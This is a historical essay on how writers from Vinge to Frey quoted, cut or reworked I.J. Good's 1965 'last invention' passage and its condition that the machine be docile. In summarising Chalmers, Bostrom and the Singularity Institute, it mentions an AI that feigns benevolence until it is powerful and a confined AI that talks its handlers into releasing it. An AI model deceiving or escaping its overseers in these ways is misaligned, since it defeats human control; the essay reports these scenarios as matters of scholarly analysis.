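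The revision also changed the quotation's layout and some of the text around it. In the Carnegie Mellon copy, the ellipsis no longer has its own line, and the forecast follows the docility clause in the same paragraph, so readers could easily suppose that Vinge had skipped only a sentence or two. The remark comparing Good's machine with Drexler's proposal is gone, and the prisoner's "helpful advice" has become "a way to escape", which removes an accidental reply to Good. The 2013 reprint has the same changes, but it marks Good's missing citations with a note in square brackets after "left far behind" that he "cites three of his earlier papers". Readers of that version can tell that Good had written about the subject before 1965, though not where or when.

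### The missing "Meta-Golden Rule"

Vinge also used an idea of Good's whose source he could not trace. While discussing how superhuman beings might treat lesser ones, he paraphrased Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He called it a "wonderful, paradoxical idea" and said that most of his friends did not believe it, because its game-theoretic payoff is so hard to state. The ordinary golden rule can benefit those who follow it, since people who are treated well can return the kindness. Under Good's version, the inferiors may be too weak to return it, and the superiors may have no reason to care how anyone treated the weak. Vinge nevertheless came back to the rule near the end of the paper, as a glimpse of the ethics that might still apply after the singularity.

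Vinge's reference for the rule begins, "Help! I can't find the source of Good's Meta-Golden Rule". He clearly remembered hearing about it sometime in the 1960s. People on the internet had pointed him to related work by G. Harry Stine and Andrew Haley on "metalaw", as it might apply to relations with extraterrestrials, but not to anything by Good. The Carnegie Mellon copy omits the discussion of the rule. The 2013 reprint restores it, and Vinge still writes that he can't find the reference. Vinge, an admirer of Good, had thus remembered hearing about one of his ideas for decades, in much the same years when the "last invention" passage left few traces in print.

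One possible source is Good's article "The Human Preserve", which he cited as forthcoming in the paper that Vinge quoted, after joking that some whales might be ultraintelligent. The British magazine *Spaceflight* published the article in September 1965. In it, Good speculated that telepathic beings secretly govern the galaxy and uphold interstellar law. The date fits Vinge's memory and the subject is close to metalaw, but neither shows that the article contains the rule.

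## Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and Chalmers, 1996 to 2013

Between 2010 and 2013, three papers on artificial intelligence quoted Good's "last invention" passage but stopped at "need ever make", leaving out his condition that the machine be docile. They were *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010); *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, by Loosemore (2011); and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013). Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which aims to prevent an intelligence explosion from ending in catastrophe.

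The longer quotation, with the docility clause, still appeared in Vinge's essay, both on the website of Ray Kurzweil's writings, under the title *What is the Singularity?*, and in the 2013 reprint. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper from the institute by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), used the least of Good's wording. It paraphrased him in three sentences and quoted only the phrase "intelligence explosion". In 2013 Yudkowsky himself quoted three of Good's sentences, without the docility clause, so the quotation did not simply get shorter over time.

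| Part of Good's paper | Vinge on Kurzweil's site | Yudkowsky and colleagues | Chalmers | Loosemore | Yudkowsky, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | kept | left out | kept | kept | kept |
| Better machines, explosion | kept | paraphrased | kept | kept | kept |
| People overtaken | kept | paraphrased | kept | kept | kept |
| Citations of earlier works | cut | left out | cut | cut | cut |
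| Last-invention clause | kept | left out | kept | kept | kept |
| Docility clause | kept | left out | cut | cut | cut |
| Science-fiction sentences | cut | left out | cut | cut | cut |
| Dated forecast | joined on | left out | mentioned separately | not in the quotation | not in the quotation |

### Where the short quotation came from

Good put a comma after "make" and then stated his condition. Chalmers, Loosemore and Yudkowsky replaced the comma with a full stop and used no ellipsis, so their readers cannot tell that the sentence continues.

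All three date the words to 1965. Chalmers lists Good's paper in his bibliography, and Yudkowsky links to a copy of it on the website Accelerating Future. None of the three quotations has Vinge's "any any man" or his extract from Good's conclusions, so nothing in them suggests they came from Vinge. But shortening Vinge's version and correcting the typing error would produce the same words. Yudkowsky could also have copied the quotation from Chalmers, whose paper he recommends on the same page.

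Chalmers had probably seen the docility clause. He reports that Good "predicts an ultraintelligent machine by 2000", and he could have learned this from Good's paper or from Vinge's essay, which he also cites. Both include the clause. He may have taken the date from somebody else, but it seems more likely that he knew the clause and left it out because he did not need it. He quotes Good at the start of the paper, where he discusses whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He turns to control about twenty pages later and does not mention Good there.

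Chalmers also makes Good's forecast sound a little too definite. Good wrote that the machine was "more probable than not" within the century, which left a substantial chance that it would not arrive. Chalmers hedges his own forecast in a similar way, putting the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and saying he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Chalmers left out Good's remarks about science fiction but did some of what Good suggested in them. Good had complained that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, but he named no story. In a footnote to his explanation of the argument, Chalmers cites John Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932). In the institute's paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues take nearly the opposite attitude to science fiction from Good's. They call the idea of a robot rebellion "the stuff of science fiction" and say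 they are interested in rational analysis, "not storytelling".

### Accelerating technology and self-improving machines

According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky wrote a 2007 essay that sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associated with Kurzweil; the "event horizon", with Vinge; and the intelligence explosion, with Good. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) helped spread the word "singularity" and predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers says that date relies on estimates of when people will be able to emulate an entire human brain.

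Good's argument does not depend on accelerating progress. It would hold even if technology had advanced slowly for a century before somebody built the first ultraintelligent machine. Technology could also accelerate for a long time without any machine designing its successor. On Kurzweil's website, however, Good appears among people who foresaw acceleration. Vinge's essay begins with the acceleration of technology and quotes von Neumann on it shortly before quoting Good. The site's copy of the essay also puts both extracts from Good in one paragraph, so his forecast reads like the end of the argument about machines designing machines.

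Yudkowsky's early writing was about speed. Chalmers quotes a few lines from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring at the Singularity*, beginning with "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." If machines as capable as people take over the design of computers, they double their own speed after two years. The next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, the next takes six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time their speed would have doubled infinitely many times. Chalmers traces this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

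In those lines the machines get faster but no more intelligent. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and says that it and Good's intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. If the two were combined, so that each doubling of speed also brought a 10% gain in intelligence, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the same four years. He adds that the laws of physics would prevent this, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. Yudkowsky's essay predicted a singularity by 2021. He later marked it "obsolete" and stopped endorsing the date.

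By 2010 the institute was putting Good's mechanism first. Yudkowsky and colleagues open their 2010 abstract with his proposal that machines would one day be "smart enough to make themselves smarter". The improved machines would see further improvements to make and "quickly" leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky and colleagues cite the 1965 paper and add that later authors, including Vinge and Kurzweil, called the same thing the singularity. This blurs the distinction Yudkowsky had drawn three years earlier.

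In Good's passage a machine designs other machines, while in the institute's paraphrase machines improve themselves. That is still fair to Good, because in his next paragraph he considers a machine that adds new equipment to itself. The paraphrase also adds "quickly," which has less support in the 1965 paper. Good had predicted a very short transition in his 1958 lecture, but the passage does not mention speed. The institute needed a fast explosion for its argument, because it feared that an AI with humanlike research ability might become superintelligent before people could develop adequate safety measures. The institute's paper acknowledges that the easiest improvements may come first and later ones may be harder, but suggests that by the time somebody writes the software there may be enough spare hardware to run many copies at high speed.

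In 2013 Yudkowsky again distinguished Good's thesis from general acceleration. His example of acceleration was a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers running software copies of human brains serve as skilled workers. Hanson concluded that the world economy would double in size roughly every few months. But nobody in the model is smarter than an existing human, so it leaves open whether a smarter agent could invent one smarter still.

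### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers defined the singularity by Good's mechanism and set out to turn the passage into a deductive argument. He first spelled out that the design step repeats, which Good does not state in the passage. A machine more intelligent than people will be better at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, then it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers concludes that there will be a sequence of ever more intelligent machines "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of", where Good had written "unquestionably".

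Chalmers then defines three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The full argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

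Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

Only the third premise comes from Good. Chalmers defends the first by arguing that people should eventually be able to emulate a brain, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that people will probably make AI by a method they can easily improve, such as programming or machine learning. He points out that sexual reproduction also produces human-level intelligence but is not such a method, because doing it better would not necessarily produce more intelligent babies.

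The case for the third premise, he says, is "essentially the argument from I.J. Good", but he starts it lower down. Good's machine must *far* surpass everybody from the outset. Chalmers needs only a machine somewhat more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and gets to "far" at the end. He writes AI₁ for the first AI+ and AI₀ for whoever created it, and calls the difference in intelligence between them δ. Each later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that exceeds AIₙ by at least δ. The steps are then:

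- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁. This is true by definition.
- Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
- If the sequence continues without end, it will reach AI++.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step, which needs what Chalmers calls a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good assumes something like this without saying so. In Chalmers's example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21%. Each machine would still design a better one, as Good said it could, and people would be left behind, but not *far* behind.

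A similar problem affects the third step, because infinitely many increases need not add up to a large one. Chalmers avoids this by treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If every machine were 10% more intelligent than its predecessor, the forty-ninth would pass that mark. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one scale for measuring intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limits it to scales that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

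Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, but he is still inclined to accept proportionality. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability between people can make an enormous difference to what they design. In his example, Turing designs a computer, while an average person designs "nothing of importance". The example is suggestive, but it concerns one exceptional person at one moment in the history of technology, and it could equally show that some inventions were easy to make at the time.

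Good's definition guarantees that the first machine is better than people at designing machines, while Chalmers starts with a single measure of intelligence and has to assume that design ability rises with it. This gives Good's wording an advantage, but only for the first generation of machines. Good says that the first machine could design "even better machines", but not that these would be better at *design*. If they were not, the process might stop.

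Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires an ability, G, for which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Programming might be an example. The argument also requires a link between G and another ability, H, that people care about, such as a kind of reasoning. If people can create systems with more G than they have, then G will explode, absent defeaters, and H will explode with it. The link matters because most things people care about do not amplify themselves. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

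This version resembles what Good said in his 1958 IBM lecture, before he had defined an ultraintelligent machine. In that lecture, the first machine only had to be "good enough" to design a better one. Chalmers cites only the 1965 paper, so he arrived independently at something close to Good's earlier, less demanding starting point.

The defeaters address a weak step in Good's second sentence, from a machine that "could" design better ones to an explosion that "would" happen. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might choose not to build AI+, or the machines might decide that creating successors was against their interests. Good answered the second possibility by saying that a reluctant machine could upgrade itself instead. Chalmers considers a different answer, that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater ones would be enough. He accepts this only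 if that machine comes first, because otherwise other AI+ systems might be able to stop it.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky quoted the passage to ask how large an effect Good's mechanism would have. "Many have since gone on to question Good's unquestionable," he wrote, and his paper treats the explosion as an open problem. He asks how much more intelligent an AI would become by using its intelligence to improve itself, and whether it could keep using each gain to produce another. He presents this as a quantitative version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

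He explains the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each one, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after twenty-eight minutes, by which time it had grown by a factor of about 16,000. Each doubling took two minutes because some of the neutrons came out late. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, it would have taken a tenth of a second.

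Yudkowsky warns that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he is not arguing by analogy. Still, Good had used similar language in 1958, predicting that artificial brains would be of little use until they approached a "critical size". Yudkowsky's opening discussion credits Good only with the 1965 paper.

Yudkowsky takes his names for three possible outcomes from the reactor. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1, because each small gain in performance requires an exponential increase in computing. An AI that invests an amount of work *w* in itself gets back only log(*w*), and reinvesting this adds little. If *w* is 1,000, the first return is about 6.91 (using natural logarithms), and reinvestment raises it by less than 0.01. In this scenario, engineers might build a machine as clever as John von Neumann and find that it was not worth the cost. This is close to Bowden's objection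 of 1962, which Good had answered with his guess about doubling the cost.

In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and growth speeds up, but no single machine matters much compared with an economy of seven billion people. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above 1. The argument for this is partly historical. Human ancestors became much cleverer without exponentially more evolution, and people have never been able to use the gains from science to make their own brains bigger or faster. An AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computer time. Yudkowsky defends the idea of a sudden explosion, but he calls his reasoning informal and asks for models that somebody could check against history.

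Good's "intelligence explosion" was thus the name for one of three possibilities. Yudkowsky still accepted Good's conclusion but no longer thought the passage was enough to establish it. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had surveyed formal models of technological growth in 2010 and found hardly any models of how an intelligence explosion could occur.

### Control without the docility clause

All of these writers acknowledged the problem that the docility clause is about. In a footnote, Yudkowsky says that whether a powerful AI would be good or bad depends "strictly on the AI's goal system", which may depend on whether its programmers have solved the problem of "Friendly AI". He treats this as a separate and much larger discussion, so it is understandable that a paper on growth rates quotes only the part of Good's sentence before the condition.

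The institute's 2010 paper is mainly about Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky and colleagues define as AI with benevolent motives that remain stable while the machine improves itself. They expect an unfriendly machine to want the energy and materials that people need to live, rather than to hate people. They illustrate stability with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill because he does not currently want people to die. In the same way, a machine that cared about people should avoid changing itself into one that did not. On this view, builders should look for a design that prefers to be friendly, rather than add a separate "conscience module" to restrain the machine against its own preferences.

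This is closer to Good's 1958 lecture, in which people give the machines their aim, than to the docility clause. The institute also warns that an unsafe AI "might actively mimic safe benevolence" until it was powerful, because people would otherwise destroy it. Such a machine would seem docile, and people might follow its advice about control when doing so was most dangerous.

Chalmers considers two kinds of constraint, one of which is on the machine's values. He suggests that it should value human survival, obedience to human commands and much else that people value, but warns that a machine told to satisfy human wishes might do so by changing them. He also asks whether greater intelligence might itself improve a machine's values. If Kant was right that a fully rational being would be moral, an intelligence explosion might lead to a morality explosion, and people would have less need to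 specify good values in advance. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a being can want anything, however rational it is.

The second constraint Chalmers proposes is confining the first systems to a simulated world, where people can study them before giving them access to the real one. He concludes that this could not hold a superintelligence, since one that can talk to people could persuade them to let it out. He therefore recommends not communicating with the machine and giving it as little information about people as possible. At least in the early stages, that rules out Good's idea that the machine would tell people how to control it.

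Chalmers and Good also disagree about the machine that will not build a successor. Good saw it as an obstacle to the explosion and explained how to get round it. Chalmers recommends designing the first systems to assign "strong negative value" to creating others, so that people could examine each generation before allowing the next. He describes the method as far from foolproof, but it might slow the explosion. In his 1958 lecture, Good had also wanted a longer transition, to give people time to adapt.

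### The 2005 reprint and the 1970 paper

Hardly any of Good's other writing reached this literature, even when people took an interest in him. Virginia Tech's statistics department issued a three-page reprint of the 1965 paper as Technical Report 05-3, dated 5 March 2005, when Good was in his late eighties. The university's record gives the reprint's length but not which of the original 58 pages it contains. The abstract comes from the introduction, so the reprint probably begins at page 31. If all three pages are Good's text, they would be pages 31 to 33, and the last would include the "last invention" passage. If one is a cover sheet, the reprint would end at page 32, immediately before the passage. In either case, it would omit the rest of section 2, the brain theory and the forecast.

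Good's 1970 paper, *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers*, had even less influence, although it considered whether people could switch off an ultraintelligent machine. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, cites it along with three other works by Good. Salamon also co-wrote the institute's 2010 paper, which cites only Good's 1965 paper among his works. A participant in a 2012 online discussion thought it odd that Muehlhauser and Salamon's article would be the first to cite the 1970 paper on machine superintelligence. It may have been the first, though an obscure earlier citation would be easy to miss.

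According to the same participant, the 1970 paper had been briefly famous for a different reason, because Good had let slip some details of his secret wartime work with Turing. Another reader had noticed the paper's mention of a wartime computing machine without realising that the machine was a secret. Good's proposal for an association to discuss the consequences of superintelligent machines attracted no such attention. The first participant suggested that the Singularity Institute was more or less what Good had proposed.

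## Bostrom, Barrat and popular writing, 2003 to 2026

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used Good's idea of a last invention in at least five works between 2003 and 2015. In two of them, a 2005 paper and a 2014 book, he named Good and quoted the "last invention" passage. He stopped before the docility clause in the paper but included it in the book. In 2013, the filmmaker James Barrat complained that writers almost always left the clause out.

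### Bostrom's five versions

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom used the idea without naming Good. His list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies begins with the claim that it "may be the last invention humans ever need to make". The paper's references do not include Good either, but they do include Vinge's 1993 essay, where Bostrom could have read the passage. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in practically every field", which is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

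Good presented the "last invention" claim as a consequence of the intelligence explosion. Bostrom instead argued that a superintelligence would be much better than any human at research, which would be true even if it never designed a better machine. He listed the creation of more advanced superintelligences as a separate point.

Bostrom put no condition on the claim, but a section of his paper discusses the machine's motives. He thought people could hand many questions to a superintelligence, including what they would want if they had thought about a problem for a very long time. Its designers would first have to give it a friendly goal. He argued that it would then stay friendly, since abandoning a goal is a poor way to achieve it. An unfriendly machine might persuade its handlers to release it, even if it could communicate only by text. In Good's docility clause, people learn how to control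 the machine from the machine itself, whereas in Bostrom's paper they can trust its advice only if they have already got its goal right. Bostrom's position is closer to Good's 1958 lecture, in which Good wanted people to give machines "the aim of serving human beings".

Bostrom also came close to Good's survival sentence. He concluded that people would probably run the least risk by developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because advanced nanotechnology could also endanger humanity, through war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both technologies, whereas a superintelligence that came first and went well could protect them from nanotechnology. Bostrom thus named a danger that could make an early machine necessary, which Good never did. His argument assumes that somebody will build superintelligence sooner or later, and it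 is weaker if waiting would give people time to make the machine safer.

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom credited Good with the first clear statement of the singularity hypothesis. He quoted the passage from the definition to "need ever make", where he put a full stop. Chalmers, Loosemore and Yudkowsky later made the same cut. Any of them could have copied the quotation from Bostrom, but the matching words don't prove it.

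Bostrom may have cut the docility clause himself. He quotes von Neumann, Good and Vinge in that order, and von Neumann also comes just before Good in Vinge's essay. Bostrom calls the essay "Technological Singularity", the title of its revised version, which includes the clause. If he took the quotation from that version, he chose to leave the clause out. A 2011 reprint of his paper on his website also omits it.

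Bostrom again does not name Good in *Superintelligence* (2009), his short answer to the website Edge's question about what would change everything. He wrote that superintelligence "would be the last invention biological man would ever need to make". "Would be" is firmer than the "may be" of 2003, and "man" is closer to Good's wording. Bostrom mentions the possibility of moving human minds into computers in the same answer, and "biological" seems to leave room for such minds to go on inventing. He called it an open question whether the consequences of superintelligence would be good or bad.

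Bostrom reused the title for his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. On page 5, he introduces "an oft-quoted passage from 1965" and prints its first three sentences, this time with the docility clause. He is also more careful about crediting Good, saying only that he "might have been" the first to set out the essentials.

The docility clause suits Bostrom's use of the passage. Immediately after quoting it, he writes that it may now seem obvious that an intelligence explosion would bring major existential risks, and he criticises the pioneers of AI for mostly failing to consider them. By his account, they expected human-level machines soon but did not think about machines that surpassed people. Good had made nearly the same complaint in 1965. In the sentence after the docility clause, which Bostrom does not quote, Good found it curious that the point came up so seldom outside science fiction.

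Bostrom avoids Vinge's term "singularity" in the book, partly because of its "techno-utopian connotations", and returns to Good's term, "intelligence explosion". Many writers had preferred Vinge's term over the previous two decades.

In his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom restated the idea as a slogan, without naming Good or attaching a condition: "Machine intelligence is the last invention that humanity will ever need to make." The talk's description quotes this sentence. TED's profile of Bostrom presents Good's own last-invention clause as the idea of Bostrom's 2014 book, in quotation marks but without Good's name.

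Nearly half of the talk, however, is about control. Bostrom doubted that people could simply switch a superintelligence off or keep it inside a secure computer, since even human hackers regularly get past such barriers. He wanted a machine that shared people's values, and proposed that it use its own intelligence to learn them. As in the docility clause, the machine would help people control it, but they would have to give it the motive to help beforehand. He urged researchers to solve as much of the control problem as they could in advance. Anyone who saw only the slogan would not have learned from it that the benefits were conditional.

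He repeated the slogan in an undated interview with Vikas Shah, *It's the ultimate invention*. There he called superintelligent AI "the last one we'll ever need to make" and compared its arrival to "a handing over of the baton".

### Barrat's complaint

In a chapter about Good in his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Barrat calls the passage a "simple and elegant proof" and quotes it as far as "need ever make", where he puts an ellipsis. Two paragraphs later he objects that two important ideas, the survival sentence and the docility clause, "almost always get left out" when people discuss Good's paper. He then prints the third sentence again, with the clause restored and emphasis added. He therefore seems to have cut the clause on purpose, so that readers would see the familiar version before learning what it lacked.

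Barrat's restoration is incomplete. He describes the sentence with the docility clause as the last in Good's paragraph, so a reader who trusted him would think that nothing else was missing, but the two science-fiction sentences come after it. Later in the chapter he quotes a passage from further on in section 2, in which Good hopes that people will take his remarks seriously "outside of science fiction".

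Barrat was mostly right about the docility clause. Of the five other quotations from 1993 to 2013 already discussed, those by Bostrom, Chalmers, Loosemore and Yudkowsky leave it out. Vinge's includes it, which is important because so many websites copied his essay. None of the five includes the survival sentence, but that sentence comes two pages before the passage, so a writer can quote the passage fairly without it. Leaving out the docility clause is more serious because it removes the condition that Good attached to his claim in the same sentence.

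Barrat thought the survival sentence mattered because it revealed Good's motive. In his reading, Good believed that people faced so many difficult problems, such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, that only better thinking could save them, and that it would come from machines. Good does not list these problems in the paper. Barrat connected the idea with Bletchley Park, where machines had helped defeat Germany, and with Good's friend Golde Holtzman telling him that the war, the Holocaust and Turing's fate were what moved Good.

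Good himself gave a less dramatic explanation. According to Barrat, Good told the statistician David Banks in a 1996 interview that studying artificial neural networks had moved him to write the paper. This fits the paper, which is mostly about the brain. The other explanation, which does not come from Good, concerns why he thought the subject urgent, so both could be true.

Barrat thought the docility clause mattered because it showed that Good knew the machine "could blow up in our faces". He also noticed, as many readers do not, that Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine, so "the machine will have to tell us itself". Barrat's claim that Good was acutely aware of the danger needs more support, because the clause does not describe what a machine that was not docile would do. Good's 1958 remark about "the extermination of the human race" would have been better evidence.

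Barrat's paraphrase of the last-invention clause, by contrast, overstates Good's claim. Barrat writes that machines would meet all of man's needs after the intelligence explosion, whereas Good claimed only that people would not need to invent things.

### Good's change of mind in 1998

In Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had spent the last four decades of his life, Barrat asked Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and close friend, whether Good had ever discussed the intelligence explosion. She recalled that he had changed his mind about it. Good's papers included a biographical note he had submitted in 1998 for the ceremony at which the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody read the note aloud, and Barrat thought that probably only Pendleton knew it existed.

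Good wrote the note in the third person. He quoted the survival sentence and said those were his words during the Cold War, but that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". His reason was that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over." Good added, "He thinks we are lemmings."

Replacing "survival" with "extinction" gives the sentence "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good presumably meant that building the machine would lead to extinction, although the sentence literally means that people could die out only if somebody built it early. The word "suspects" shows that he held this view tentatively, and he gave no probability for it.

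Good did not give competition as a reason in section 2 of the 1965 paper. In the note, he doesn't explain how competition makes the outcome unavoidable, but he probably meant that no country would dare to stop while another might continue. The comparison with lemmings, which are popularly believed to follow one another over cliffs, suggests the same thing. On this argument, people could understand the danger and still be unable to avoid it. Vinge had made a similar point about competition in 1993.

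Barrat called the note a "late-in-the-game U-turn". It surprised him because he had always grouped Good with optimists such as Kurzweil. Readers who knew Good's warnings of 1958 and 1970 would have been less surprised. Good had long thought that the machine might be disastrous, and in 1998 he came to suspect that it would be. He did not withdraw his argument for an intelligence explosion. He also repeated a remark from the 1965 introduction, that man would probably construct the "deus ex machina" in his own image.

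In the note, Good also connected the survival sentence with the Cold War. This gives some support to Barrat's view that Good had been thinking about the dangers of the time, though Good still did not say which ones.

### Copies of the cut version

A spring 2017 course page at Roanoke College lists quotations from *Our Final Invention*. One is the last-invention clause without the docility clause, so the shortened version spread from the book in which Barrat complained about it. The list also includes the survival sentence and Barrat's comments explaining the omitted clause, which say that control "isn't a given" and that the machine will have to tell people how to achieve it.

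Barrat printed the shortened version first, and someone looking for a famous quotation might well copy it and not correct it after reading further. The person who made the list kept Barrat's ellipsis but put it outside the quotation marks, and credited Good's remark about extinction to Barrat.

The quotations page on organism.earth begins with the survival sentence, then quotes the passage and ends it with a full stop after "need ever make". Further down, it quotes less familiar lines from section 2, including Good's remark that machines have the advantage in speed and people in imagination, so the compiler had apparently seen more of the paper than the usual extract. Someone who has the original can therefore still leave out the clause, although the compiler might have copied this one paragraph from another writer.

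### Tegmark, Aschenbrenner and the reports

The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the passage in the fictional story that opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Nautilus magazine also published the story, as *The Last Invention of Man*, a title that leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile. In the story, a group called the Omega Team secretly builds an AI, Prometheus, and concentrates on making it good at programming AI systems because they accept Good's argument. Tegmark quotes that argument through to the end of the docility clause. His only change to the words he quotes is an added comma after "any man".

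When the team starts Prometheus on a Friday morning, it programs AI systems slightly worse than they do but vastly faster. It finishes redesigning itself for the first time within an hour, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version has far exceeded their expectations. It is still bad at many other things, so it is not an ultraintelligent machine by the definition Tegmark has just quoted. It is closer to the "good enough" machine of Good's 1958 lecture.

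The Omegas control Prometheus by confining it rather than relying on its docility. They keep it off the internet, run the programs it writes inside a simulated computer, and wipe the simulation's memory after each task. They decide against selling computer games because they could not confine the games in the same way. But they follow Prometheus's business plans and come to regard the machine as a "perfect oracle". They take its advice on almost everything except how to control it, which is the only advice Good's condition required. Tegmark, whose story is itself science fiction, also ended his quotation just before Good's defence of the genre.

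Two critical writers also kept the docility clause. Leonardo Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, a review of Tegmark's book, quotes all of Good's third sentence, though he describes popular non-fiction about AI as "hardly less alarmist" than news stories. *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, opens by quoting the passage through "under control".

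Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the passage as an epigraph in *Situational Awareness* (2024), his essay series about the approach of superintelligence. Like others before him, he ends it with a full stop after "need ever make". He links to an archived file from Virginia Tech's statistics department, goodtechreport.pdf. This is presumably the university's 2005 reprint of Good's paper, in which case it probably contains the passage. Just before the epigraph, Aschenbrenner mentions both "the power" and "the peril" of superintelligence, so he was not ignoring the danger.

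His argument starts from a narrower ability than Good's. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he writes. He also tries to estimate how fast the explosion would be:

- By 2027, he expected, a leading company would have enough chips to run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred people doing the work in 2024.
- He assumed that this enormous increase in effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because the automated researchers would still have limited computing power for experiments.
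- AI algorithms had been getting more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. Ten times that rate is five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, in a single year.

He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and expects it to take AI from the level of human researchers to superintelligence within about a year, or at most a few years. He considers several objections, including that some parts of research may be hard to automate and that new ideas may become harder to find. He thinks the most important objection is the shortage of computing power. The tenfold figure is his judgement of how far automated researchers could overcome that shortage, and his conclusion depends heavily on it. Still, he gives reasons and numbers for a step that Good simply called unquestionable.

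Reports written to prepare people for an intelligence explosion describe it in a similar way. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, explains that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it. A company that had trained one automated researcher could therefore run a great many copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would produce a century's technological progress in a decade. Both use Good's term, but in both arguments a very large number of artificial researchers would be enough to start the explosion, even without an ultraintelligent machine.

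Writers in this period have generally left out Good's remarks about science fiction, but they still address the intelligence explosion's association with it. Bostrom began his TED talk by admitting that some people found the subject "science fiction-y". Aschenbrenner says self-improving AI requires "no sci-fi". The Future of Life Institute concedes that an intelligence explosion may sound like science fiction but says scientists take it seriously. Good thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously, whereas these writers mostly try to separate the idea from it.

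By 2025, Good's phrases had also become titles. Barrat called his next book about AI *The Intelligence Explosion*, and a podcast was named *The Last Invention*.

### Good as a target

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, quoted only the last-invention clause in the Taipei Times (2026). He paraphrased the intelligence explosion and left out the condition that the machine be docile. He wrote that Good's idea had become "the secular gospel of Silicon Valley" and gave several reasons to doubt it.

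Frey argued first that the weakest link in a chain of discovery limits the whole chain. AI might speed up early medical research, but a new drug also has to pass clinical trials, get regulators' approval and be manufactured. Second, he argued that a machine would have to outperform people who were using AI. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but researchers showed in 2023 that an amateur could reliably defeat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions. Third, he argued that a lot of practical knowledge is not written down. Delegations from several countries had to visit Henry Ford's factories because they could not learn his methods from blueprints.

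The Go example does not count against Good's claim as he worded it, because a machine with such a weakness would not be ultraintelligent. The argument about unwritten knowledge is stronger, though a sufficiently intelligent machine might learn by watching people work, as apprentices do. Frey replies that people might not cooperate and that European privacy law would obstruct recording on that scale. These are good reasons to expect delays, but they don't show that the machine would be unable to learn if people let it watch.

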